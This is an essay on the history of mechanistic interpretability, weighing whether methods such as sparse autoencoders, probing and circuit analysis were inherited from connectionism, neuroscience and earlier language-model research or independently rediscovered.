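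The newer community entered language research in 2021, when the Circuits researchers turned from images to language. Many of its members came from outside language research or even machine learning, often because they thought language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Many researchers in the older community therefore didn't know the newer one existed.

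When the newer researchers began publishing at academic conferences, some more established researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community rediscover complicated geometric shapes in activations.

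Saphra and Wiegreffe selected these posts, so they don't show how common the complaint was. The way activation patching was credited is better evidence that the newer community sometimes missed earlier work. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classified the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic, which suggests that the label had little to do with method.

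Causal scrubbing, a method developed by safety researchers, tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. A commenter on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* suggested that it might duplicate work by Geiger, Icard and Potts, but admitted to not having looked closely.

Potts makes a more detailed complaint in *Methodological disaster zone*, his 2026 notes on a song he wrote about the field. He traces sparse autoencoders to Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes and a 2013 proposal by Makhzani and Frey. As far as he knows, the first method to use them to understand learned representations of language was SPINE, in 2017. It worked on fixed word vectors rather than the changing activations of a language model, but its goals were the same. Potts thinks all this early work deserves much more credit. He also writes that most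 negative results about sparse autoencoders carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise the method. He isn't neutral on this last point, because he helped create a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did badly.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that the newer community repeats old debates, such as how much a correlation can prove. The history of random baselines supports this. Some probing studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes that weren't carefully designed could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in 2025. But Tony Plate had given Elman much the same warning by 1990. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose account of language research begins in 2016, don't mention it. So the older community may have repeated an earlier debate too, although a careful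 experimenter could also think of a random baseline independently.

Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to the older community if its authors have close ties to language-processing conferences. Sorting papers by social ties is a reasonable way to describe a social divide, but it can't also provide independent evidence that those ties, rather than methods, separate the groups. The evidence for that claim is their examples of methods both groups use. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also participants in the dispute, since both have earlier papers that they cite as part of the older community's work.

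Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and they say nobody should take the interest and opportunities it brings for granted. They consider its approach new and important for image networks. In language models, earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. They also note that funding and students' interest gave older researchers good reasons to adopt the label, so its spread is weak evidence that their methods had changed.

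### Sharkey's paradigm

The complaints of reinvention mostly concern a gap of about five years, but Sharkey looks much further back. Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn's account of science for a new field that has not yet agreed on its theories, methods and standards. Sharkey argues that the field never was pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited almost all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

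He lists four inherited ideas:

- Networks represent things.
- A representation can be spread over many neurons.
- Representations can be added on top of one another, as in Smolensky's work.
- Networks can build abstract representations from simpler ones, as in the visual system.

His list of methods begins with searching for the inputs that most activate a unit, which he compares to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 experiments. He compares interventions on networks to burning or cooling parts of a brain, or stimulating them with light, and adds that both fields use dimensionality reduction and sparse coding to analyse data. He also thinks the two fields reward similar discoveries. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, interpretability researchers reported one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

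Within this paradigm, Sharkey identifies two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers had to show that deep networks contained any understandable structure. They succeeded, but polysemantic neurons then put the approach in crisis. As far as Sharkey knows, researchers first found such neurons in deep networks in 2016, whereas neuroscientists had observed mixed selectivity perhaps as early as 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and the search for features as directions, soon followed by sparse autoencoders. Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis too, and that parameter decomposition, which is still at an early stage, might become part of a third.

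Sharkey's lists show convincingly that the fields resemble each other, but "inherits" is a stronger claim. He sometimes puts it more loosely, calling the methods "spiritually identical". If interpretability researchers had inherited nearly all of neuroscience's concepts, polysemantic neurons shouldn't have caused a crisis. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation" from what neuroscientists already believed, and explains it as a failure to import some ideas. By his dates, about 25 years separated Olshausen and Field's 1997 work from the second wave. Either a late import or independent rediscovery would explain this delay. Sharkey was on one of the teams that brought sparse autoencoders to language models, so he could have said where his team found the idea, but he says only that the method was already well known in the older fields.

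Sharkey also concedes that his thesis depends on perspective. Someone who treats mechanistic interpretability as part of machine learning could call it pre-paradigmatic, since its researchers have had to fight for acceptance there and establish agreed facts and methods. Sharkey considers this view equally valid, and says he prefers his own partly because of his path into the field.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that Sharkey's examples of inherited ideas date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, so it is doubtful whether they belong to neuroscience. The reader also noted that removing or strengthening something to see what happens is a basic experiment in almost every science. This is a serious objection to using ablation as evidence of inheritance from neuroscience, because interpretability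 researchers would surely have thought of it anyway. Sparse coding is better evidence because it is a procedure with a specific formula.

Another reader objected that Sharkey had left out most research on explainable AI, including work that discussed the problems he lists. The table shows the same gap. Sharkey covers neuroscience in detail but says very little about the older language-processing community, while Saphra and Wiegreffe do the reverse.

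Adam Shai discussed with Sharkey whether Sussillo and Barak's method applies to current networks. He also doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from earlier approaches. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with activations in place of parameters and found that it read almost as well. Sharkey answered that he had not called the approach a new paradigm or even a new wave. A third commenter, TsviBT, asked what researchers should call a field without a satisfactory paradigm for its most important problems. This dispute is mainly about words, since Sharkey agreed that researchers needn't be happy with the paradigm they have.

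In his reply to Shai, Sharkey also played down the practical importance of his thesis. He had once thought that interpretability researchers should know more about connectionism and computational neuroscience. He still believed that this knowledge could have saved them some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability had largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

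### Lines through psychology and neuroscience

Davies and Khakzar compare saliency methods to behaviourism, which explained behaviour by stimuli and responses and ignored mental states. They compare mechanistic interpretability to the cognitive revolution of the 1960s, when psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. They use this comparison to separate the aim of finding out what a network represents from the aim of finding out what operations it performs on those representations. Elman's cluster trees would serve the first aim, and the analysis of the addition network would serve the second.

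The distinction is useful, but the historical parallel is weak. Davies and Khakzar themselves say that the study of saliency and of internal neurons emerged at about the same time, so one didn't displace the other. Connectionists, who were themselves cognitive scientists, had begun examining hidden units more than 20 years before either. A history that included them would start with people looking inside networks. Davies and Khakzar also write that people have considered all but the very simplest neural networks black boxes since their introduction. That exception would cover the symmetry detector but probably not NETtalk.

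*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) goes back further, to Hinton diagrams. It also says that early circuit studies of image networks "could be seen to recapitulate" neuroscientists' work on how cells in three visual areas respond to contours. Bereska and Gavves likewise compare the move towards studying networks' internals with advances in neuroscience, without claiming that one caused the other. Philosophers have debated since at least 1993 which parts or patterns of a network carry its representations, and Williams and colleagues consider this a forerunner of the debate over whether language models represent concepts as directions.

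*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes representation engineering, in which researchers find and edit a model's representations of concepts, as "inspired by" the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience. That view explains cognition through the activity of whole populations of neurons. This is a stronger claim, one of influence, and a historian could check it against what the inventors of representation engineering wrote.

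*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) draws a warning from the history of neuroscience. Many interpretability researchers find a component that affects some behaviour and treat this as an explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what the parts did much better after they proposed the steps of the computation. This lesson is useful even if no interpretability researcher learned a method from neuroscience, because it depends only on the two fields having a similar problem.

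### How far the histories count as evidence

The histories are good evidence of what their writers considered related at the time. Barez and colleagues go back to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on what certain networks could represent. Minsky and Papert studied the limits of a network design rather than the inside of a trained network, so including them broadens the field's history more than including Hinton or Elman does. Saphra is one of the paper's 27 authors, but the history she wrote with Wiegreffe two years earlier began in 2016. She may have changed her mind about what belongs in the field's past, but the two papers also had different purposes. The earlier one was meant to explain a recent dispute, which hardly required discussing Elman.

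If a history leaves out earlier work, that is therefore only weak evidence that the writer didn't know about it. Sharkey says in a footnote that the first wave arguably began with the 1986 backpropagation paper. He leaves the paper out of his main account because people usually restrict mechanistic interpretability to deep networks from about 2012 on, a cut-off he calls "somewhat arbitrary". Without the footnote, a reader might have concluded that he didn't know the paper.

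Agreement between the histories is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors are not independent of one another. Belinkov, whose complaint Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, co-wrote Mueller and colleagues' survey. Saphra and Wiegreffe also thank him, Olah, Nanda and Barez for discussing their paper with them. These conversations probably made the paper more accurate, especially about Olah's choice of words, but they also mean that several histories may rely on the same few people's memories.

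Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the story of the two communities, but change it by writing that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe described the fear of catastrophe as a motive of many researchers in the newer community. The motives they attributed to both communities were curiosity, social responsibility and the wish to improve their tools.

Counting publications doesn't solve the problem either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found isolated publications between 2010 and 2022, and 23 in 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960 in 2024. They warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term, and pick up unrelated work from other sciences. The results from before 2020 may be such unrelated work,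 so they don't show that anyone used the term in Olah's sense before he did. The search would also miss Elman's work, because he wrote 30 years before Olah introduced the term.

None of the histories reports what the Circuits researchers had read before 2020. Barez and colleagues include Elman in their 2026 history, so at least one of them knew his work by then. To find out whether Olah and his colleagues knew it when they began, one would have to look at their careers and the reference lists of their papers.

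## Citations, careers and shared methods as evidence of influence

A citation shows that a paper's authors knew of a work by the time they published, though a colleague may have only just pointed it out to them. An acknowledgement can reveal a conversation that the citations don't reflect. A few landmark papers can't show how common such acknowledgements are across the field.

### The 2020 essay on circuits

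*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Circuits programme, using examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Of its 44 references, three date from 1962 or earlier, one from 2001, and the other 40 from 2009 or later. It cites nothing from the connectionist period, including the work of Elman and Smolensky and Hinton's early work. It also omits Olshausen and Field's papers on sparse coding, so the omission isn't specific to connectionism.

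Olah and colleagues do cite neuroscience. They give Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 experiments as an example of the classic methods behind some of their tests. To check that a unit detects curves, for example, they found the photographs that activate it most and showed it artificial curves at different angles, much as Hubel and Wiesel had shown bars to a cat. They also cite five later papers to compare networks with brains. Three use artificial vision networks to model biological neurons, and two support the idea that brains have curve detectors too.

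The essay by Olah and colleagues claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues write that others had already suggested versions of the first and third claims, but they don't say this about the second. Yet Rumelhart and colleagues had read a complete algorithm from the weights of their symmetry detector in 1986. Olah and colleagues had expected the weights to be messy and were surprised to find meaningful structure. They could have read the 1986 paper and still been surprised, because a network with 17 weights and biases is a poor guide to one with millions.

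The earliest comparison of networks that Olah and colleagues cite for their third claim is from 2015. The essay cites neither Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who compared the cluster trees of separately trained networks in 1987, nor Laakso and Cottrell, who measured the similarity between networks in 1998. This omission is more informative than most, because Olah and colleagues were naming precedents here and chose only recent ones. They also checked what curve detectors do by looking at which units in later layers use them. This is close to examining what Lehky and Sejnowski had called a unit's projective field, but the essay doesn't cite them either.

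A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, though. The essay doesn't cite the 1986 backpropagation paper, although InceptionV1 learned by backpropagation. Researchers often stop citing an idea once everyone in the field knows it. Hinton also co-wrote three of the essay's references: the 2012 paper on the image network AlexNet, a 2015 review of deep learning, and a 2019 paper on comparing networks' representations. His earlier ideas could have reached the Circuits researchers through his later work.

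### Conversations with neuroscientists

In the essay's acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn for their deep engagement with possible connections to neuroscience. They also note that Olah had presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience.

Olah and colleagues say that advice from the neuroscientist Brian Wandell made their work much stronger. In 2019, he challenged them for not using tuning curves, which plot how one neuron's response changes as a single property of the stimulus varies, and stressed the importance of families of neurons. Their published essay lists tuning curves among its methods and includes a test of a whole family of curve detectors. As an image of a curve rotates, one detector gradually stops responding and the detector for the next angle takes over, until the family has covered all 360 degrees. This test probably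 reflects Wandell's advice. It is good evidence of influence from a living neuroscientist, rather than from the older literature.

They also borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology, a field that histories of interpretability rarely mention. They use it for a pattern that recurs across circuits, much as systems biologists use it for recurring patterns in networks such as those that regulate genes. In the acknowledgements, they credit Barry and Nikita Obidin with introducing Cammarata to the idea.

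But contact with an expert doesn't always lead to the transfer of a method. In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists including Bruno Olshausen, who had introduced sparse coding with Field in 1996. The essay calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge and suggests either "unfolding" a network so that each neuron represents one feature or training it not to develop such neurons. It relates the problem to research on disentangled representations but doesn't mention sparse coding. Three years later, sparse autoencoders became the field's leading method for this problem. The essay gives no sign that the idea came from Olshausen, though a historian who had only the acknowledgements might have guessed that it did.

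### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues discussed older work more directly in their 2022 paper on superposition, writing that the idea wasn't new and that earlier interpretability papers had considered it. They also described it as closely related to distributed and population codes in neuroscience and deep learning, and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. This shows that they knew of the resemblance by 2022, but not where they got the idea. Sharkey thinks Gabriel Goh may have been the first to write about the superposition hypothesis, in a 2016 blog post. Goh later co-wrote the circuits essay with five others.

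Olah returned to the comparison in May 2023 in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. He calls distributed representations a classic idea in both neuroscience and connectionism, and says that people often asked how superposition related to it and that his team had thought more about the relationship since the 2022 paper. So at least some of the engagement with connectionism came after the theory, partly in response to readers' questions. This is what one would expect if the team had developed the theory largely on its own and examined the resemblance later, but they might also have known the connectionists' work all along and explained the connection only when asked.

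The evidence for sparse autoencoders is much better. Barez and colleagues say the method builds directly on sparse coding, and they cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper, a 2000 paper by Lewicki and Sejnowski, a 2006 paper by Lee and others, and Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes. Sharkey also lists a 2021 paper by Yun and others. Olshausen co-authored that paper, which applied dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse coding, to a transformer's activations.

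The link is convincing because the name, the purpose and the two-part objective all carried over, and because Sharkey, who worked on the method himself, calls it already well known. Similar general aims alone would be much weaker evidence. But the method began with a model of the visual cortex, so the link doesn't show that the same researchers had learned anything from Elman's analyses of hidden units.

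### The global workspace study

The clearest statement of influence concerns the global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare part of a language model's activity to the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words, hold in mind and reason with. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that the theory "inspired much of our work".

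The neuroscientists also influenced the study while it was under way. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026. Anthropic's report was still changing during these discussions, partly in response to their questions. They mark the passages in their commentary that discuss findings they received after their first draft.

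The neuroscientists and the interpretability researchers both describe this influence, and their accounts agree. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux had developed a theory of what a brain does with information, which gave the interpretability researchers something to look for in language models. This differs from the influence behind sparse autoencoders, because a method for analysing activations can be useful whatever the network does, while the theory is relevant only if language models share some organisation with brains. The documented influence again comes from neuroscience, and neither group's statement mentions connectionism.

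### From Elman's sentences to language models

Elman's work might have reached the field through research on language. He tested whether a recurrent network could make a verb agree with a distant subject, and later researchers asked similar questions about much larger networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe list five studies from 2016 and 2017 that analysed linguistic structure in neural networks, mostly recurrent ones such as LSTMs. At least one researcher, Tal Linzen, co-wrote both one of these studies and the published report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in 2018.

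The earlier step, from Elman to the studies of 2016, is harder to establish from the field's histories. Citations of Elman in those studies would document it, but Saphra and Wiegreffe don't trace the studies' sources that far back. According to Barez and colleagues, Karpathy and others in 2015, and Li and others in 2016, took an approach that Zeiler and Fergus had developed for looking inside image networks and extended it to recurrent networks. Karpathy and colleagues found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. On this account, part of the language research descended from work on images, although it studied the kind of network that Elman had made popular.

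The 2020 Circuits essay cites Karpathy's study, so there is a documented link between this research and the Circuits programme. The essay also cites four other works on language, including two on a single unit that tracks the sentiment of reviews. The Circuits researchers therefore knew of some analyses of language networks before they began studying such networks themselves. The link goes back to 2015, but the citation doesn't show whether they knew of earlier work.

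The idea that directions represent concepts could also have come from language research. In 2013, the program word2vec popularised word vectors whose differences capture relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe think this work clearly influenced methods for steering language models. They trace the methods for interpreting word vectors to earlier research on distributional semantics, which derived a word's meaning from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Elman's word classes also came from word order, but a researcher could have learned from this statistical work to treat meanings as vectors without reading Elman.

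Language researchers also continued to use some of the early methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the older language community still tends to use automata theory as an analytic tool, and that interest in it is small but growing in mechanistic interpretability. Giles helped to develop the extraction of finite-state machines in 1992 and co-wrote an evaluation of such methods in 2017, so that later work did not depend on anyone rediscovering the technique.

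### What a citation count can measure

Counting citations across many papers avoids the problem of choosing a few landmarks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report a count Saphra made of papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. More than three times as many of these papers cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited any of the main language processing conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that machine learning researchers treated image recognition as central to their field and language as an application.

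This helps explain how researchers who came from image recognition could enter language research in 2021 without knowing much of its literature. But the count covers one conference in one year and includes machine learning papers of every kind, so it doesn't measure what interpretability researchers read. It also can't show links to connectionism, since many of the early papers appeared in psychology journals and edited books.

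A citation count meant to measure influence would have to separate the reasons for citing a paper. For example, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) cites a 1985 article by Rumelhart and McClelland, which a simple count would record as a link between interpretability and connectionism. But it cites the article only as an example of why researchers should be clear about the level at which they are explaining a system, not as the source of any method for analysing networks.

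### Careers

Researchers can carry methods from one field to another without citing anyone. Trenton Bricken, the first author of one of the two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders, had a background in computational neuroscience. In part of his doctoral research, he studied how attention in transformers approximates sparse distributed memory (Pentti Kanerva's model of human memory) and how a brain might implement attention. He very likely knew about sparse codes in neuroscience before he worked on language models. His career makes it more likely that the method came from neuroscience, but it can't establish which member of a large team suggested it.

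Wes Gurnee is a more recent example. Before he led the global workspace study, he co-wrote *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, which recommends the methods and theories of neuroscience to interpretability researchers. That paper shows that he knew about neuroscience by 2024, and Anthropic's statement shows that he and his colleagues then used it.

Moves from neuroscience to interpretability may be rare. In his reply to Adam Shai, Sharkey found it surprising how few neuroscientists had taken up the mechanistic study of large image and language models, given how similar the methods and objects of study are. He credits the early interpretability researchers with seeing a field where few others did. This is his impression, not a count, but it is in some tension with his claim that interpretability inherited nearly everything from neuroscience and connectionism. If few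 neuroscientists moved, most of what interpretability inherited must have come through reading, teaching or conversation.

Some early researchers stayed in the field. Sejnowski, who helped build NETtalk in the 1980s, was working on sparse coding in 2000. Sussillo, who developed the search for fixed points with Barak, was still studying the dynamics of trained networks in 2024. Their careers show that the older line of research never completely stopped, although much of it continued outside the community that calls its work mechanistic interpretability.

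### Other explanations for the likeness

Two groups can use the same method because both know the same mathematics. Mozer and Smolensky's measure of relevance and attribution patching share a formula, but both follow from approximating a curve by a straight line, a standard step in calculus. Anyone who wants to estimate the effect of changing an activation without rerunning the network is likely to arrive at it. Similarly, Olah and colleagues explained superposition in 2020 by the fact that a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. They could have learned this from mathematics without reading Smolensky.

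Studying similar objects can also lead to similar methods. Connectionists and interpretability researchers both had networks trained with backpropagation, could record every unit, and found that many units made little sense alone. If this explains the likeness, methods should differ where the objects differ, and to some extent they do. The search for fixed points suits recurrent networks and has had little use in standard transformers. Sharkey points out that neuroscientists mostly study activity and rarely study connection strengths, and he suspects this is because synapses are much harder to measure. Hinton in 1986 and the Circuits researchers in 2020 could look up every weight, and both studied them. This pattern would arise whether or not the later researchers had read the earlier work.

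A shared method is therefore stronger evidence of influence the more specific it is. The reader of Sharkey's post who called ablation a basic experiment in almost any science also asked what interpretability would look like if computational neuroscience had never existed. The reader was less sure that researchers would still have been so inclined to plot activations in a few dimensions. Nobody can test this, and researchers could have taken PCA from statistics anyway. But the question is worth asking about each method separately, because the answers may differ.

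Teaching is the hardest route to trace. Bau's (2024) notes for a class on neural networks, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, first consider the idea that single neurons stand for single concepts, then turn to Hinton and McClelland's alternative. A student from that class might use distributed representations for years without citing a paper from 1986. Ng's course notes could have spread sparse autoencoders in the same way. Bau's class shows how the older ideas are reaching new researchers, but it took place four years after the circuits essay, so it doesn't explain how they reached Olah.

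A shared education can also make independent work look like borrowing. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* recommends the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, the first level is the task, addition. The second is the procedure, such as adding decimal digits and carrying, and the third is the machinery, which may be gears or a chip. While the paper was in preparation, another group published a separate argument for using Marr's levels in interpretability. Both groups took the idea from a framework that brain scientists widely teach and use, though someone who knew only the dates might think one had copied the other.

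Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides to interpretability often begin their review of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relies on such a guide may miss the studies of 2016, let alone those of 1986. Recent entrants are therefore more likely to rediscover earlier findings, but this is weak evidence about the field's founders, who began before the guides existed.

### How much time the older work would have saved

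The history of work on polysemantic neurons is the best evidence against Sharkey's estimate that knowing the older work would have saved some time, but not a huge amount. Olah had emphasised the problem by 2018, but Sharkey himself writes that the field then went several years without much noticeable progress on it, and the method researchers eventually adopted was more than 20 years old.

Besides the method, however, researchers needed a reason to think that polysemantic neurons came from many sparse features sharing a few dimensions, and evidence, which Elhage and colleagues supplied in 2022, that training can produce such arrangements. They then had to train autoencoders on the activations of language models and find ways to check the results. Olshausen and Field's papers could not have shown whether any of this would work. An earlier start might have saved at most two or three years on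 this one problem. It would have saved even less time on the many methods that follow from ordinary calculus and statistics. For those, the older papers would have been more useful for their warnings, such as Plate's about averages, than for their techniques.
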